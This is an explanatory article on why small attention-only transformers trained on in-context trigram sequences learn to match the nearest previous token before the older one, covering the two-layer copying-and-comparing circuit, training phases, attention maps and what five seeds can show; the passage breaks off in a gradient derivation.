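# Why small transformers learn to match the nearest previous token first

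## The task and the parts of a small transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call it the standard architecture for large language models. Large models are hard to analyze, so researchers also train very small ones, with two layers and an alphabet of three or five symbols, on artificial sequences whose statistics they control.

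In one such task, the next symbol depends on the two symbols before it. Small transformers trained on this task first learn to find earlier occurrences of the most recent symbol and predict from what followed them. They learn only later to also compare the symbol before the most recent one. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) saw this order in five training runs with different random starts, and conjectured that a component called the skip connection makes the nearest comparison easier to learn.

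### Tokens, attention and layers

A token is one item of a sequence. In a language model it is a word or a piece of a word, and here it is a letter from a tiny alphabet. In next-token prediction, the model takes a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ and outputs a probability for every token that could come at position $T+1$.

Inside the network each position has a vector, a list of numbers, which at the start encodes only the token at that position. To use the context, the network has to move information from one position to another. An attention head does this: it lets each position gather information from earlier positions, weighted by scores. From the vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ at position $i$ the head computes three further vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices. The query $\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q\mathbf{h}_i$ stands for what position $i$ asks for, the key $\mathbf{k}_i = W_K\mathbf{h}_i$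 for what the position offers when a later one makes the comparison, and the value $\mathbf{v}_i = W_V\mathbf{h}_i$ for what the head copies when query and key agree. The output of the head at position $i$ is

$$
\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad
a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m)} .
$$

The score $\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiply the same scores by five and the first position takes more than 0.999 of the weight. A head with large weights therefore comes close to picking out single positions, and a head with small weights blends many. (Many implementations also divide the score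 by the square root of the vector length, which the learned matrices can absorb.)

Both sums stop at position $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, keeps later tokens out of the prediction. Without it, a model in training could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

The formula uses only the contents of the vector at position $j$, not where $j$ lies, so a position encoding has to supply information about order. One common kind adds a learned number to the score for each distance $i-j$. This distance is the lag, the number of positions back a head looks, so lag 1 is the position just before. The tokens one and two places before a given position are its (−1)-token and (−2)-token, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on lag 1 is a previous-token head. Varre and colleagues simplify further in their main model, where the first-layer scores are a table of learned numbers, one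 for each pair of positions, and don't depend on the tokens.

Heads that work side by side form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A skip connection carries each position's own token past the attention layer unchanged. A standard transformer adds the heads' outputs to what the skip connection carries. The simplified model instead concatenates them into a longer vector, which keeps the parts separate for the next layer and for a researcher. This does not change which functions the network can represent. Suppose the first layer has two heads, one at lag 1 and one at lag 2. The vector leaving position $t$ then holds three tokens. The heads supply $x_{t-1}$ and $x_{t-2}$, and the skip connection supplies $x_t$, so no head has to learn to supply it.

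A second layer can compare such vectors across positions, which is enough for a simple kind of pattern completion. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so models with a single layer have none. Full-size language models also have feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector separately. The smallest models omit these and use only attention.

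### Training

The matrices begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives each of three possible tokens probability 1/3 has a loss of $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. If it instead gives probability 0.6 to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is 0.51. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over every position in the sequence, while some later experiments use only the last position.

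Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Collect all the weights in one long list $\theta$ and write $L(\theta)$ for the average loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes the opposite way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the gradient comes from a batch of example sequences. Varre and colleagues used batches of 128 and 16,384 steps of Adam, a variant that adapts the step for each weight separately.

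The loss may fall unevenly during training. A plateau is a long stretch in which it hardly falls at all. One possible cause is a near-stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is almost zero even though the model has not solved the task. When each step is proportional to the gradient, the steps there are tiny, and the weights can stay near that point for a long time.

A run also depends on random choices of starting weights and training sequences, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and code should give the same results. Repeating a run with different seeds tests whether a result depends on those random choices.

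### The in-context n-gram task

Edelman and colleagues introduced the task in its simplest form, where each token depends only on the one before it, and then extended it to longer histories. In an n-gram sequence, the next token depends only on the last $n-1$ tokens, so the sequence is a Markov chain of order $n-1$. A transition table has one row for each possible history, and each row lists the probabilities of the next token. Varre and colleagues mainly study a vocabulary of five tokens with $n=3$, where the table has 25 rows of five probabilities, one row for each possible pair of preceding tokens.

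The task is "in-context" because every sequence gets a new table. The experimenter's program draws the table's rows at random, generates a sequence from them, and discards the table. If all sequences shared one table, training could store it in the weights. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that the weights can instead hold only what the sequences have in common, which is the kind of rule and how the program draws its parameters. The model has to work out each particular table from the sequence itself, by counting.

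Feder and Urbanke also measured how well transformers learn the common part in training, using coin flips whose bias varies between sequences. They trained one small transformer only on biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on biases from the whole range. On sequences with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. An exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

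The random rows come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive probabilities that sum to 1. In the symmetric version, a single number $\alpha$ controls the shape. At $\alpha=1$, every such list is equally likely. Larger values make near-uniform lists more likely, and smaller values make lopsided lists more likely, in which one or two tokens take most of the probability. Varre and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ in their main experiment, so many rows have one token that is clearly the most likely, which a counting rule can detect.

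Each sequence contains little data to count. It is 32 tokens long, so a token follows a complete pair in 30 places, spread over 25 possible pairs. Each pair therefore appears 1.2 times on average, while a single token appears about six times.

### Counting what followed

The natural predictor for this task finds earlier places where the recent tokens occurred and counts what came next. Varre and colleagues call it the k-gram estimator. It compares the last $k-1$ tokens:

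$$
\hat p_k(x_{T+1}=s)=\frac{\sum_{j=k}^{T}\mathbf 1\{(x_{j-k+1},\dots,x_{j-1})=(x_{T-k+2},\dots,x_T)\}\;\mathbf 1\{x_j=s\}}{\sum_{j=k}^{T}\mathbf 1\{(x_{j-k+1},\dots,x_{j-1})=(x_{T-k+2},\dots,x_T)\}} .
$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the candidate positions $j$ whose preceding tokens match the end of the sequence, and the numerator counts how many of those positions hold the token $s$. For $k=1$ there is nothing to match, so the estimator gives token frequencies (the unigram rule). For $k=2$, the bigram rule, it requires the nearest-token match, $x_{j-1}=x_T$. For $k=3$, the trigram rule, it also requires the older-token match, $x_{j-2}=x_{T-1}$.

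Take the sequence

A B C B A A B C C B A B

and predict the thirteenth token. The last token, $x_{12}$, is B and the second-last, $x_{11}$, is A.

| What has to match | Candidate positions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ($k=1$) | all 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Nearest token: B just before the candidate ($k=2$) | 3, 5, 8, 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Older token only: A two before the candidate | 3, 7, 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
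| Both ($k=3$) | 3, 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Token frequencies favour B. The nearest-token match rules B out and leaves A and C level. With both matches only C remains.

The third row skips the most recent token, so it is not strictly a k-gram estimator, but it is as legitimate a partial solution as the second row. It is the more useful of the two here only because of these particular twelve letters. Over many random tables, neither token has the advantage. Varre and colleagues note that when the program draws the tables uniformly at random, the tokens nearest the end matter no more than the older ones within the history. A model could therefore just as well learn the older-token match first, which makes the observed order puzzling.

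Counting alone is also somewhat unreliable when there are few observations. The trigram rule gives C a probability of 1 after only two observations, and it gives no prediction when the pair has not occurred before, because the denominator is zero. If the program draws every row independently from the same Dirichlet distribution, the best predictor adds $\alpha$ to each count before dividing by the new total. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) give this result for histories of any length in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. With $\alpha=0.5$, the example gives C a probability of $2.5/3.5\approx 0.71$ and the other two tokens 0.14 each.

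D'Angelo and colleagues also show that strict counting is only a limiting case of what a two-layer attention circuit can compute. With finite weights the circuit gives every candidate position some influence, and more to those that match better. For a history of two tokens, and without a special start-of-sequence token, candidate $j$ has the weight

$$
w_j=\exp\big(\beta_1\mathbf 1\{x_{j-1}=x_T\}+\beta_2\mathbf 1\{x_{j-2}=x_{T-1}\}\big),
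$$

and the prediction is the weighted share of each token among the candidates. Suppose each match multiplies the weight by ten. In the example, positions 3 and 8 then count 100 each, positions 5, 7 and 11 count 10, and the five other positions that have two predecessors count 1. C gets a probability of 0.86, A 0.09 and B 0.06. Now switch off the older match by setting $\beta_2=0$: A and C tie at 0.46, much as under the bigram rule. Put in these terms, the finding is that training raises $\beta_1$ well before $\beta_2$.

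A full-size language model also shows signs of both comparisons. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on passages from novels. A token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token receives 1.71 times the usual attention for its distance. This rises to 3.80 times if the two tokens before it match the two most recent tokens. Oskin measured a finished model, so the results can't show which comparison it learned first.

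### Two meanings of recency

The learning order is a recency effect in the sense that the comparison using the most recent token develops first. Recency here means lag, counted back both from the end of the sequence and from each candidate position. The distance between the end and the candidate doesn't matter, so the k-gram estimator counts position 3 as much as position 8.

Recency more often means a trained head's tendency to weight later matches more than earlier ones. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on predictions. Their prompts repeated one token among random others, with a different successor each time. Mistral gave higher probability to the later successors, while Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, gave higher probability to the earlier ones. In Gemma, the successors given higher probability shifted from the middle of the prompt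 towards the end as repetitions increased.

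## How two attention layers compare recent tokens

To count what followed a full match, a transformer has to compare the last few tokens of the sequence with the tokens just before each candidate position. But an attention head can compare only one vector with another, and each vector initially encodes a single token. Varre and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that the first layer gathers each position's recent history into its vector and the second layer compares those vectors. When the weights are large, the model computes exactly the n-gram estimator.

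### Layer 1: copying

For an n-gram task the first layer has $n-1$ heads, and head $h$ copies the token $h$ positions back. In row $i$ of the head's table of scores, the entry for position $i-h$ is a constant $c$ and every other entry is 0, so the softmax gives position $i-h$ the weight $e^c/(e^c+i-1)$. At position 12 with $c=10$ that is 0.9995. The head's value matrix is the identity, which passes the token on unchanged. For large $c$, position $t$ therefore holds

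$$
r_t=(x_t,\;x_{t-1},\;\dots,\;x_{t-n+1}).
$$

Each entry is a block of numbers, the one-hot vector of a token, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere.

The first few positions have no token that far back, so the heads copy the first token of the sequence instead. This can produce a false match. For example, if a sequence starts with A and ends in A A, position 1 appears to follow two As. One such error has little effect in a long sequence, and D'Angelo and colleagues remove it with an extra second-layer term that suppresses positions without a full history.

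### Outputs side by side

A standard transformer would add the three blocks together. The twelve-token example ends in B, A, B, so with the alphabet in the order A, B, C, the blocks are $(0,1,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Their sum is $(1,2,0)$, which records one A and two Bs but not their order. If the blocks are kept side by side instead, a researcher can see which token came from which position.

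Adding the heads' outputs need not lose this information. If the vectors are long enough, each head's value matrix can move its output to coordinates that no other head uses, so the sum contains the same blocks. Varre and colleagues use this to extend their construction to the standard architecture. But training may not keep the outputs separate. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, note that the outputs can overlap and that it is hard to tell which directions of the vector carry which information.

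The separated design goes back to *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), where Friedman, Wettig and Chen built transformers that could be converted into readable code after training. In their models, each module reads a fixed set of variables and writes a new one to its own address. Nichani and colleagues generalized this into the disentangled transformer, in which every layer appends its heads' outputs to the vector, and proved it equivalent to the ordinary attention-only transformer. A layer with $m$ heads multiplies the length of the vector by $m+1$. In Varre and colleagues' main model, two heads turn 5 numbers per position into 15.

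Even when the parts of a model are readable, a tidy description of the whole may be wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) separately evaluates three versions of each model, which may give different answers: the soft version that training adjusts, the hard version that makes a single choice at each step, and the extracted program.

### Layer 2: comparing

The second layer has a single head. Its query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, which for $n=3$ the construction sets to

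$$
M=W_Q^{\top}W_K=c\begin{pmatrix}0&I&0\\0&0&I\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The rows belong to the three blocks at the last position $T$ and the columns to the three blocks at the candidate $j$. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they encode the same token and 0 if not, so each identity matrix $I$ works as an equality test. The score $r_T^{\top}M\,r_j$ is then $c$ times the number of matches. For general $n$ it is

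$$
\text{score}(T,j)=c\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\mathbf 1\{x_{j-l}=x_{T+1-l}\}.
$$

The equality tests sit one step off the diagonal because the model is at position $T$ but predicts position $T+1$. Candidate $j$ stands in for $T+1$, so the token just before $j$ must equal the token just before $T+1$, which is $x_T$. If the tests were on the diagonal, the head would compare candidates with position $T$ itself. Position $T$ would match best, and the model would predict a repeat of the last token.

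The first column of $M$ is all zeros, so the comparison doesn't use the candidate's own token, which the head copies as its value. The bottom row is all zeros because neither match uses head 2's copy at the last position. The nearest-token match compares head 1's copy at the candidate with $x_T$, which comes through the skip connection. The older-token match uses head 1's copy at the last position.

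Nichani and colleagues have a version without the shift. At the last position only, each head attends one step less far back, so that corresponding blocks can be compared directly. The table of first-layer scores must then treat the last position differently from the others, and Varre and colleagues point out that this works only for sequences of one fixed length.

The softmax multiplies a position's weight by $e^c$ for every match. As $c$ grows, the positions with the most matches take all the weight and share it equally. If some positions match fully, the head averages their tokens, as the n-gram estimator does. If none match fully, the circuit uses the best partial matches.

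This average is already a list of probabilities, because the simplified model has no skip connection around the second layer and no final softmax. A standard transformer ends in a softmax, which exponentiates its input. To get the same probabilities, Varre and colleagues add a feed-forward layer that takes logarithms before the softmax.

### The twelve-token example

The sequence was A B C B A A B C C B A B. After layer 1, position 12 holds its own token, B, and copies of the two tokens before it, A and B. The second layer therefore searches the copies from head 1 for a B and the copies from head 2 for an A.

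| Position | Own token | Copy from head 1 | Copy from head 2 | Score, both heads on | Score, head 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A | $2c$ | $c$ |
| 5 | A | B | C | $c$ | $c$ |
| 7 | B | A | A | $c$ | 0 |
| 8 | C | B | A | $2c$ | $c$ |
| 11 | A | B | C | $c$ | $c$ |
| 12 | B | A | B | 0 | 0 |

Positions 4, 6, 9 and 10 score 0 in both cases. Positions 1 and 2 have no older token, so they repeat the first token, A, in its place. They score $c$ with both heads on and 0 with head 2 off.

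With both heads on, positions 3 and 8 are the only full matches, and both hold the same three tokens, C, B, A. If layer 1 copies perfectly, these two positions together receive 44% of the second layer's weight at $c=1$, 98% at $c=5$ and 99.99% at $c=10$. Since both hold C, the predicted probability of C approaches 1, the trigram estimate, as $c$ grows.

Setting head 2's value matrix to zero switches it off. The third block is then zero at every position, whatever the head attends to. The construction also removes the equality test that used this block, leaving only the nearest-token match. Positions 3, 5, 8 and 11 score $c$ and the other eight score 0, so for large $c$ the model averages C, A, C and A. This gives A and C probability one half each, as under the bigram rule. With head 1 off as well, all scores are equal and the model returns the token frequencies.

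Varre and colleagues also give a second set of weights that implements a bigram model without an idle head. Every first-layer head copies the token at lag 1, and the second layer compares $x_T$ with each copy. With two heads, a match then scores $2c$ instead of $c$, but the prediction is the same for large $c$.

### What trained models contain

Hand-set weights prove that the circuit is possible, but gradient descent could still find a different one. Nichani and colleagues trained disentangled models with one head per layer on sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token. Nearly all the weights stayed small, and the large ones formed three blocks. The first, in layer 1, picked out the position on which each token depends. The second, in layer 2, was an identity matrix that compared the last token with the copies made by layer 1. The third read out the averaged token.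 When each token depended on two or three earlier tokens and layer 1 had as many heads, each head learned to copy one of them.

D'Angelo and colleagues looked for the circuit in two models trained on histories of two tokens with an alphabet of five. One was a disentangled transformer, and the other was a standard transformer that sums its outputs and has learned token vectors and a feed-forward layer. The rows of the transition table were related, so histories with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations. After a million training steps, both models had one first-layer head copying at lag 1 and one at lag 2. The disentangled model's second layer also had the shifted identity blocks of $M$, though with unequal weights for the two lags. Both models gave some weight to positions where only one of the two tokens matched.

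In a third model, D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the circuit by hand and trained only two numbers, the weights of the nearest-token and older-token matches. This model predicted about as well as the fully trained models, which is good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of what the trained models do on this task.

The evidence from the other experiment, with independent rows and no start-of-sequence token, is weaker. The model's first layer started as a pair of hard copying heads and was free to change during training. The result therefore shows that training kept the heads, but not that it would have found them. The published attention maps also come from runs that converged, so they don't show how often training converges.

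A symmetry in the task explains why the second layer tests for equality. Renaming the tokens does not change the task, since the program draws the tables without regard to the names. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that training preserves this symmetry if the starting weights have it and the steps are infinitely small. Under these conditions, the second layer can test only whether two copied tokens are equal. The symmetry does not favour either lag, so it can't explain why the model learns the nearest-token match first.

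### One head for the whole history

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers with one head each can represent the estimator for a history of any length $k$ without a separate head for each lag, provided the model also has feed-forward layers. The first-layer head blends the last $k$ tokens before a position and gives lag $i$ a weight proportional to $3^i$, so the oldest token has the most weight. Different histories give different blends, so the blend preserves the order of the tokens.

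For a history of two, the weights are 0.25 at lag 1 and 0.75 at lag 2. In the twelve-token example, positions 3 and 8 both follow A B, so each gets the blend $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. The last position, 12, needs the same blend, with 0.25 on its own token, B, and 0.75 on the A before it. But its head has blended the two tokens before position 12 and produced $(0.25, 0.75, 0)$.

An earlier construction used a third attention layer to supply the missing blend, and Ekbote and colleagues show that a second head in the first layer would also do. In their main result the feed-forward layer works it out from the blend already there. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, so a threshold can identify it. The layer then subtracts that token, multiplies what is left by three, and adds the position's own token from the skip connection. At position 12 this gives

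$$
3\,(0.25,\,0.75,\,0)-\tfrac{9}{4}\,(0,1,0)+\tfrac14\,(0,1,0)=(0.75,\,0.25,\,0).
$$

The second attention layer scores each candidate by the cosine between the two blends, which is 1 only for a full match.

In this circuit, the score of a partial match depends on which token agrees. Position 7, where only the older token agrees, has a cosine of 0.95, while positions 5 and 11, where only the nearest token agrees, have cosines of 0.1. Position 12 matches at neither lag but still reaches 0.6, because its blend contains the right tokens in the wrong order. Excluding position 7 requires a multiplier about twenty times as large as in the circuit with separate heads, where a missing match always lowers the score by a full $c$.

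The single-head model uses fewer weights. By Ekbote and colleagues' formulas, with five tokens and sequences of 32, their one-head model has 11,022 weights for any length of history. Nichani and colleagues' multi-head model has 16,243 weights for a history of two and 180,523 for a history of ten. However, each weight in the one-head model needs more digits of precision as the history grows.

Training can also produce this solution. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on sequences from a two-token vocabulary, where each token depends on the previous three. Its first-layer attention rose from lag 1 to lag 3 and was zero beyond, as in the construction. Their proof that gradient descent finds such a circuit covers only a history of one token, where the head doesn't have to combine lags. Varre and colleagues also saw a single head attend to both lags when they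 added feed-forward layers to their model. That head formed directly after the unigram plateau, without a separate bigram stage.

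## What training shows

The evidence for the learning order comes from a few training runs. Edelman and colleagues compared a model's predictions with those of simple rules during training. Varre and colleagues looked at where the heads attended.

### Phases in the predictions

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on bigram sequences, and the loss fell in two quick drops with a long plateau in between. They compared the model's predictions with the unigram rule, the bigram rule and a uniform rule that gives every token the same probability. The predictions started out uniform, stayed close to the unigram rule during the plateau, and switched to the bigram rule at the second drop. A one-layer model never did better than the unigram rule, even with eight times as much training.

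Edelman and colleagues then trained a model on trigram sequences of length 200, with three possible tokens. The model again had two layers and no feed-forward layers, but now had three heads per layer. They drew every row of the transition table from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=1$ and trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.03, using about 125,000 sequences in batches of 64, or roughly 2,000 steps. Training now went through four phases: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. By the end, the loss was close to the best possible. With only one head per layer the loss stayed high, though they note that later work succeeded with one head after long enough training.

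The bigram phase is the part that bears on the learning order. Edelman and colleagues identified it by measuring how far the model's prediction at the last position was from each rule. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a rule gives token $s$ the probability $p(s)$ and the model gives it $f(s)$, the divergence is

$$
D(p\,\|\,f)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{f(s)} .
$$

It is zero when the model and the rule agree, and large when the model gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the rule.

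The twelve-token sequence A B C B A A B C C B A B shows how this measure can tell the two matches apart. Suppose again that a match multiplies a candidate's weight by ten. A model that makes only the nearest-token match then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.46, 0.09 and 0.46. A model that makes only the older-token match gives them 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57. With plain counts for the rules, the divergences are:

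| Rule | Model with nearest match only | Model with older match only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Token frequencies (unigram) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Nearest token (bigram) | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Older token only | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Both tokens (trigram) | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The model that uses the nearest match is closest to the bigram rule, while the model that uses the older match is further from the bigram rule than from any other rule.

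Edelman and colleagues did not include the older-token rule in their comparison, but the bigram phase is still good evidence that the model learned the nearest-token match first in this run. The program draws the rows of the table independently, so on average the nearest and older tokens shift the next-token probabilities in unrelated directions. A model that learned the older match first would therefore move away from the unigram rule without getting closer to the bigram rule, and there would be no bigram phase.

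This is still only one run, and we can't tell from the predictions how the heads produced them. During the bigram phase, all three first-layer heads could have attended to lag 1, or one could have done so while the other two did nothing useful. Edelman and colleagues inspected the heads of their bigram models and found that the first layer ended up attending to the previous token. For trigrams, they published only the loss and the predictions.

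When the bigram experiment was repeated with ten seeds, all ten runs went through the same stages, and only the length of the plateau varied. This makes it less likely that the stages are an accident of one seed. But a bigram task has only one match to learn, so these runs can't show which of two matches a model learns first.

### Where the heads attend

Varre and colleagues trained their simplified model, with two heads in the first layer, on the five-token trigram task. They used a constant learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls the weights towards zero. Training used about 2.1 million sequences. They measured the loss on 65,536 others and drew the attention maps of the first layer's heads at each plateau.

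An attention map is a grid in which each row shows how much weight one position gives to itself and to each earlier position. If a head attends evenly, row 4 has four weights of 1/4 and row 10 has ten weights of 1/10. A previous-token head has weights near 1 in a line just below the diagonal. For a head at lag 2, the line is one step further down.

At the start both maps were uniform. Each head then passed on an average of all the tokens so far, which holds no information about their order, so the second layer had no particular neighbour to compare. Next, both heads moved to lag 1. The loss dropped and settled on a new plateau, where the model behaved like the bigram rule. Finally one head stayed at lag 1 while the other moved to lag 2, and the model became a trigram estimator. (Varre and colleagues call the bigram plateau the first in their text and the second in their figures. It is the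 second if one counts the unigram plateau.)

The older-token match developed when one of the two heads stopped attending at lag 1. Until then, both heads had made the same copy, as in the hand-set bigram model without an idle head. The nearest-token match kept working after the change because the other head still made the copy that this match requires.

The maps also show that the order held across positions. Whole heads moved to lag 1, even though the table of first-layer scores would have allowed some rows to move to lag 1 and others to lag 2. The rows are not independent trials, however, because the same second-layer weights are applied to the copies at every position. Once those weights compare a head's copy with the last token, every row of that head benefits from moving to lag 1.

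Varre and colleagues saw a similar staircase in the test loss when each token depended on the previous three. The plateaus lined up with the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram rules, and the loss finally reached that of the 4-gram rule. On their own, these plateaus are weaker evidence about lags than the attention maps, because their heights show how many tokens the model compares but little about which ones. If an older token is as informative on average as the nearest, a model that matches only the older token should have about the same loss as one that matches only the nearest.

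### The same order in an ordinary transformer

The simplified model differs from a standard transformer in ways that might affect the order of learning. It keeps the heads' outputs side by side, and its second layer has a fixed value matrix instead of a learned one. Varre and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an ordinary attention-only transformer, once with one-hot vectors for tokens and positions and once with learned vectors.

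They also changed several other settings. The vocabulary had three tokens, $\alpha$ was 1, and training lasted 4,096 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, with slight weight decay. Three tokens form only nine possible pairs, so each pair occurs about 3.3 times in a sequence of 32, compared with 1.2 times in the main experiment.

| | Edelman and colleagues | Varre and colleagues, simplified model | Varre and colleagues, ordinary transformer |
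|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sequence length | 200 | 32 | 32 |
| Dirichlet $\alpha$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First-layer heads | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Position information | one learned vector per lag | one learned score per pair of positions | one vector per position |
| Training sequences | about 125,000 | 2.1 million | 0.5 million |
| What they recorded | predictions | attention maps | attention maps |

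The heads again started out uniform, and lag 1 again came before lag 2. The only difference was at the bigram plateau, where either both heads attended to the previous token, or one did while the other had not yet formed. An unformed head can later move to lag 2 without ever having attended to lag 1, so the order doesn't depend on both heads first attending to the previous token.

The order of learning stays the same across these experiments, although they differ in vocabulary, sequence length, number of heads and how the model receives position information. This is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on one particular setting. But each design except the simplified model has only one or two published runs.

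### Five seeds

For the simplified model, Varre and colleagues repeated the main experiment with five seeds and drew both heads' attention maps at the second plateau. They write in the text that the transformer "more often attends to the (-1)-token first", but in the caption that it "never attends the (-2)-token before attending (-1)-token" across the five seeds.

The caption is more exact than the text, since it refers to five particular runs and there was no exception among them. In the text, "more often" may be loose wording for five out of five. But the same sentence refers to "all the experiments", so there may have been other runs, some of which went the other way. Varre and colleagues don't mention any such run.

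The figure also has only one snapshot per seed, so it would not show whether a head had briefly attended to lag 2 on its way to the plateau. The five runs establish that the model was matching the nearest token by the time it settled on the bigram plateau.

How much can five runs prove? Varre and colleagues give no statistical test, but the calculation is short. If each run were equally likely to begin with either lag, all five would begin with lag 1 with probability

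$$
\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac1{32}\approx 3\% .
$$

One could argue for doubling the 1/32 probability to 1/16, because five runs that all learned lag 2 first would have been just as striking. But 1/32 is fairer if the main run had already suggested lag 1 before the test. Either way, a random choice between the two lags is a poor explanation of the result.

Ruling out occasional exceptions is much harder. If a fraction $e$ of all seeds lead to the older match first, the probability that five runs contain no exception is $(1-e)^5$. This is 59% if one seed in ten is an exception and 33% if one in five is. It falls to 5% only when the exception rate reaches about 45%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. Five clean runs are therefore compatible both with an order that always holds and with one that holds for only about 55% of seeds.

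Adding the other published runs would lower the bound only to 28% at best. Those are the main run of the simplified model, the two runs of the ordinary transformer and Edelman and colleagues' trigram run. They would bring the total to nine clean runs at most, because the main run may already be one of the five. The 28% figure also assumes that every design has the same exception rate, which nobody has checked.

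Lowering the bound below 5% would take 59 runs without an exception, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Edelman and colleagues report that each of their training runs took less than ten minutes on a single GTX 1650 Ti, a modest graphics card, so 59 runs at that speed would take under ten hours.

There is some reason to try other starting weights. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that starting weights can decide which of several equivalent circuits a three-layer transformer learns on a bigram task. All five runs here drew their starting weights from the same distribution, and more seeds from that distribution would show how reliable the order is only under that distribution.

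Only attention maps or predictions saved during training can show which match a model learned first. In the disentangled model that D'Angelo and colleagues trained, the second layer gives the match on the nearest token more weight than the match on an older token. They link this to their data, where a match on the nearest token is the better guide to what comes next. But its larger final weight doesn't show that this match developed earlier.

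### When the separate stage disappears

In one run, Varre and colleagues added feed-forward layers and trained the model on trigram sequences of 64 tokens, again with a vocabulary of five. A single head came to attend to both lags, and there was no bigram stage; the only intermediate plateau was at the unigram rule.

Feed-forward layers can make such a blend of two tokens usable, as in the one-head circuit of Ekbote and colleagues. A model with these layers can therefore gain access to both tokens through one head in one step, without needing a second head to learn to attend to lag 2.

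Feed-forward layers do not always remove plateaus. When Edelman and colleagues added them to their bigram models, the curves became a little noisier but the stages remained. A bigram model passes through only the unigram plateau. That plateau also remained in Varre and colleagues' run, but the pause between the two matches disappeared.

It is less clear that the order itself disappeared. Varre and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient for this run, and the gradient was small on the plateau and spiked at the jump. Neither curve shows how the head's weights on the two lags grew during the jump. Lag 1 may have gained weight slightly before lag 2, with lag 2 following too soon for a plateau to form between them. Attention maps saved every few steps through the jump would show whether this happened.

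Although this case is a single run, it matters because full-size language models also have feed-forward layers. If one head usually learned both lags at once in such models, the separate nearest-token stage would be peculiar to attention-only transformers. However, D'Angelo and colleagues' standard transformer also had a feed-forward layer, and its heads still ended up attending to separate lags. Its data and position encoding differed from those in Varre and colleagues' run, so feed-forward layers may lead to a blended head only under some conditions. D'Angelo and colleagues published maps of only the finished model, so it is unclear whether the model went through a bigram stage during training.

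## Why the matches are learned one at a time

Once the attention-only models had learned to match the nearest token, their loss hardly fell for a long stretch, although the trigram rule would have given a lower loss. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient almost vanishes at weights that make only some of the matches, which helps explain why the models didn't start learning the older match right away. Other work explains why heads first copy the same token and later copy different ones. Together these results explain why learning happens in stages, but not why the nearest token comes first.

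### How the errors cancel

The proof starts from a formula for the gradient. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $s$, and $p(s)$ the true probability under the sequence's table. The average cross-entropy for one sequence is $-\sum_s p(s)\ln f(s)$. Its derivative with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is $-\sum_s p(s)\,\partial_i \ln f(s)$, where $\partial_i$ stands for the effect of a small change in that weight. The model's probabilities always sum to 1, so $\sum_s f(s)\,\partial_i\ln f(s)=\sum_s\partial_i f(s)=0$. Adding this zero and averaging over tables and sequences gives

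$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb E\sum_s\big(f(s)-p(s)\big)\,\partial_i\ln f(s).
$$

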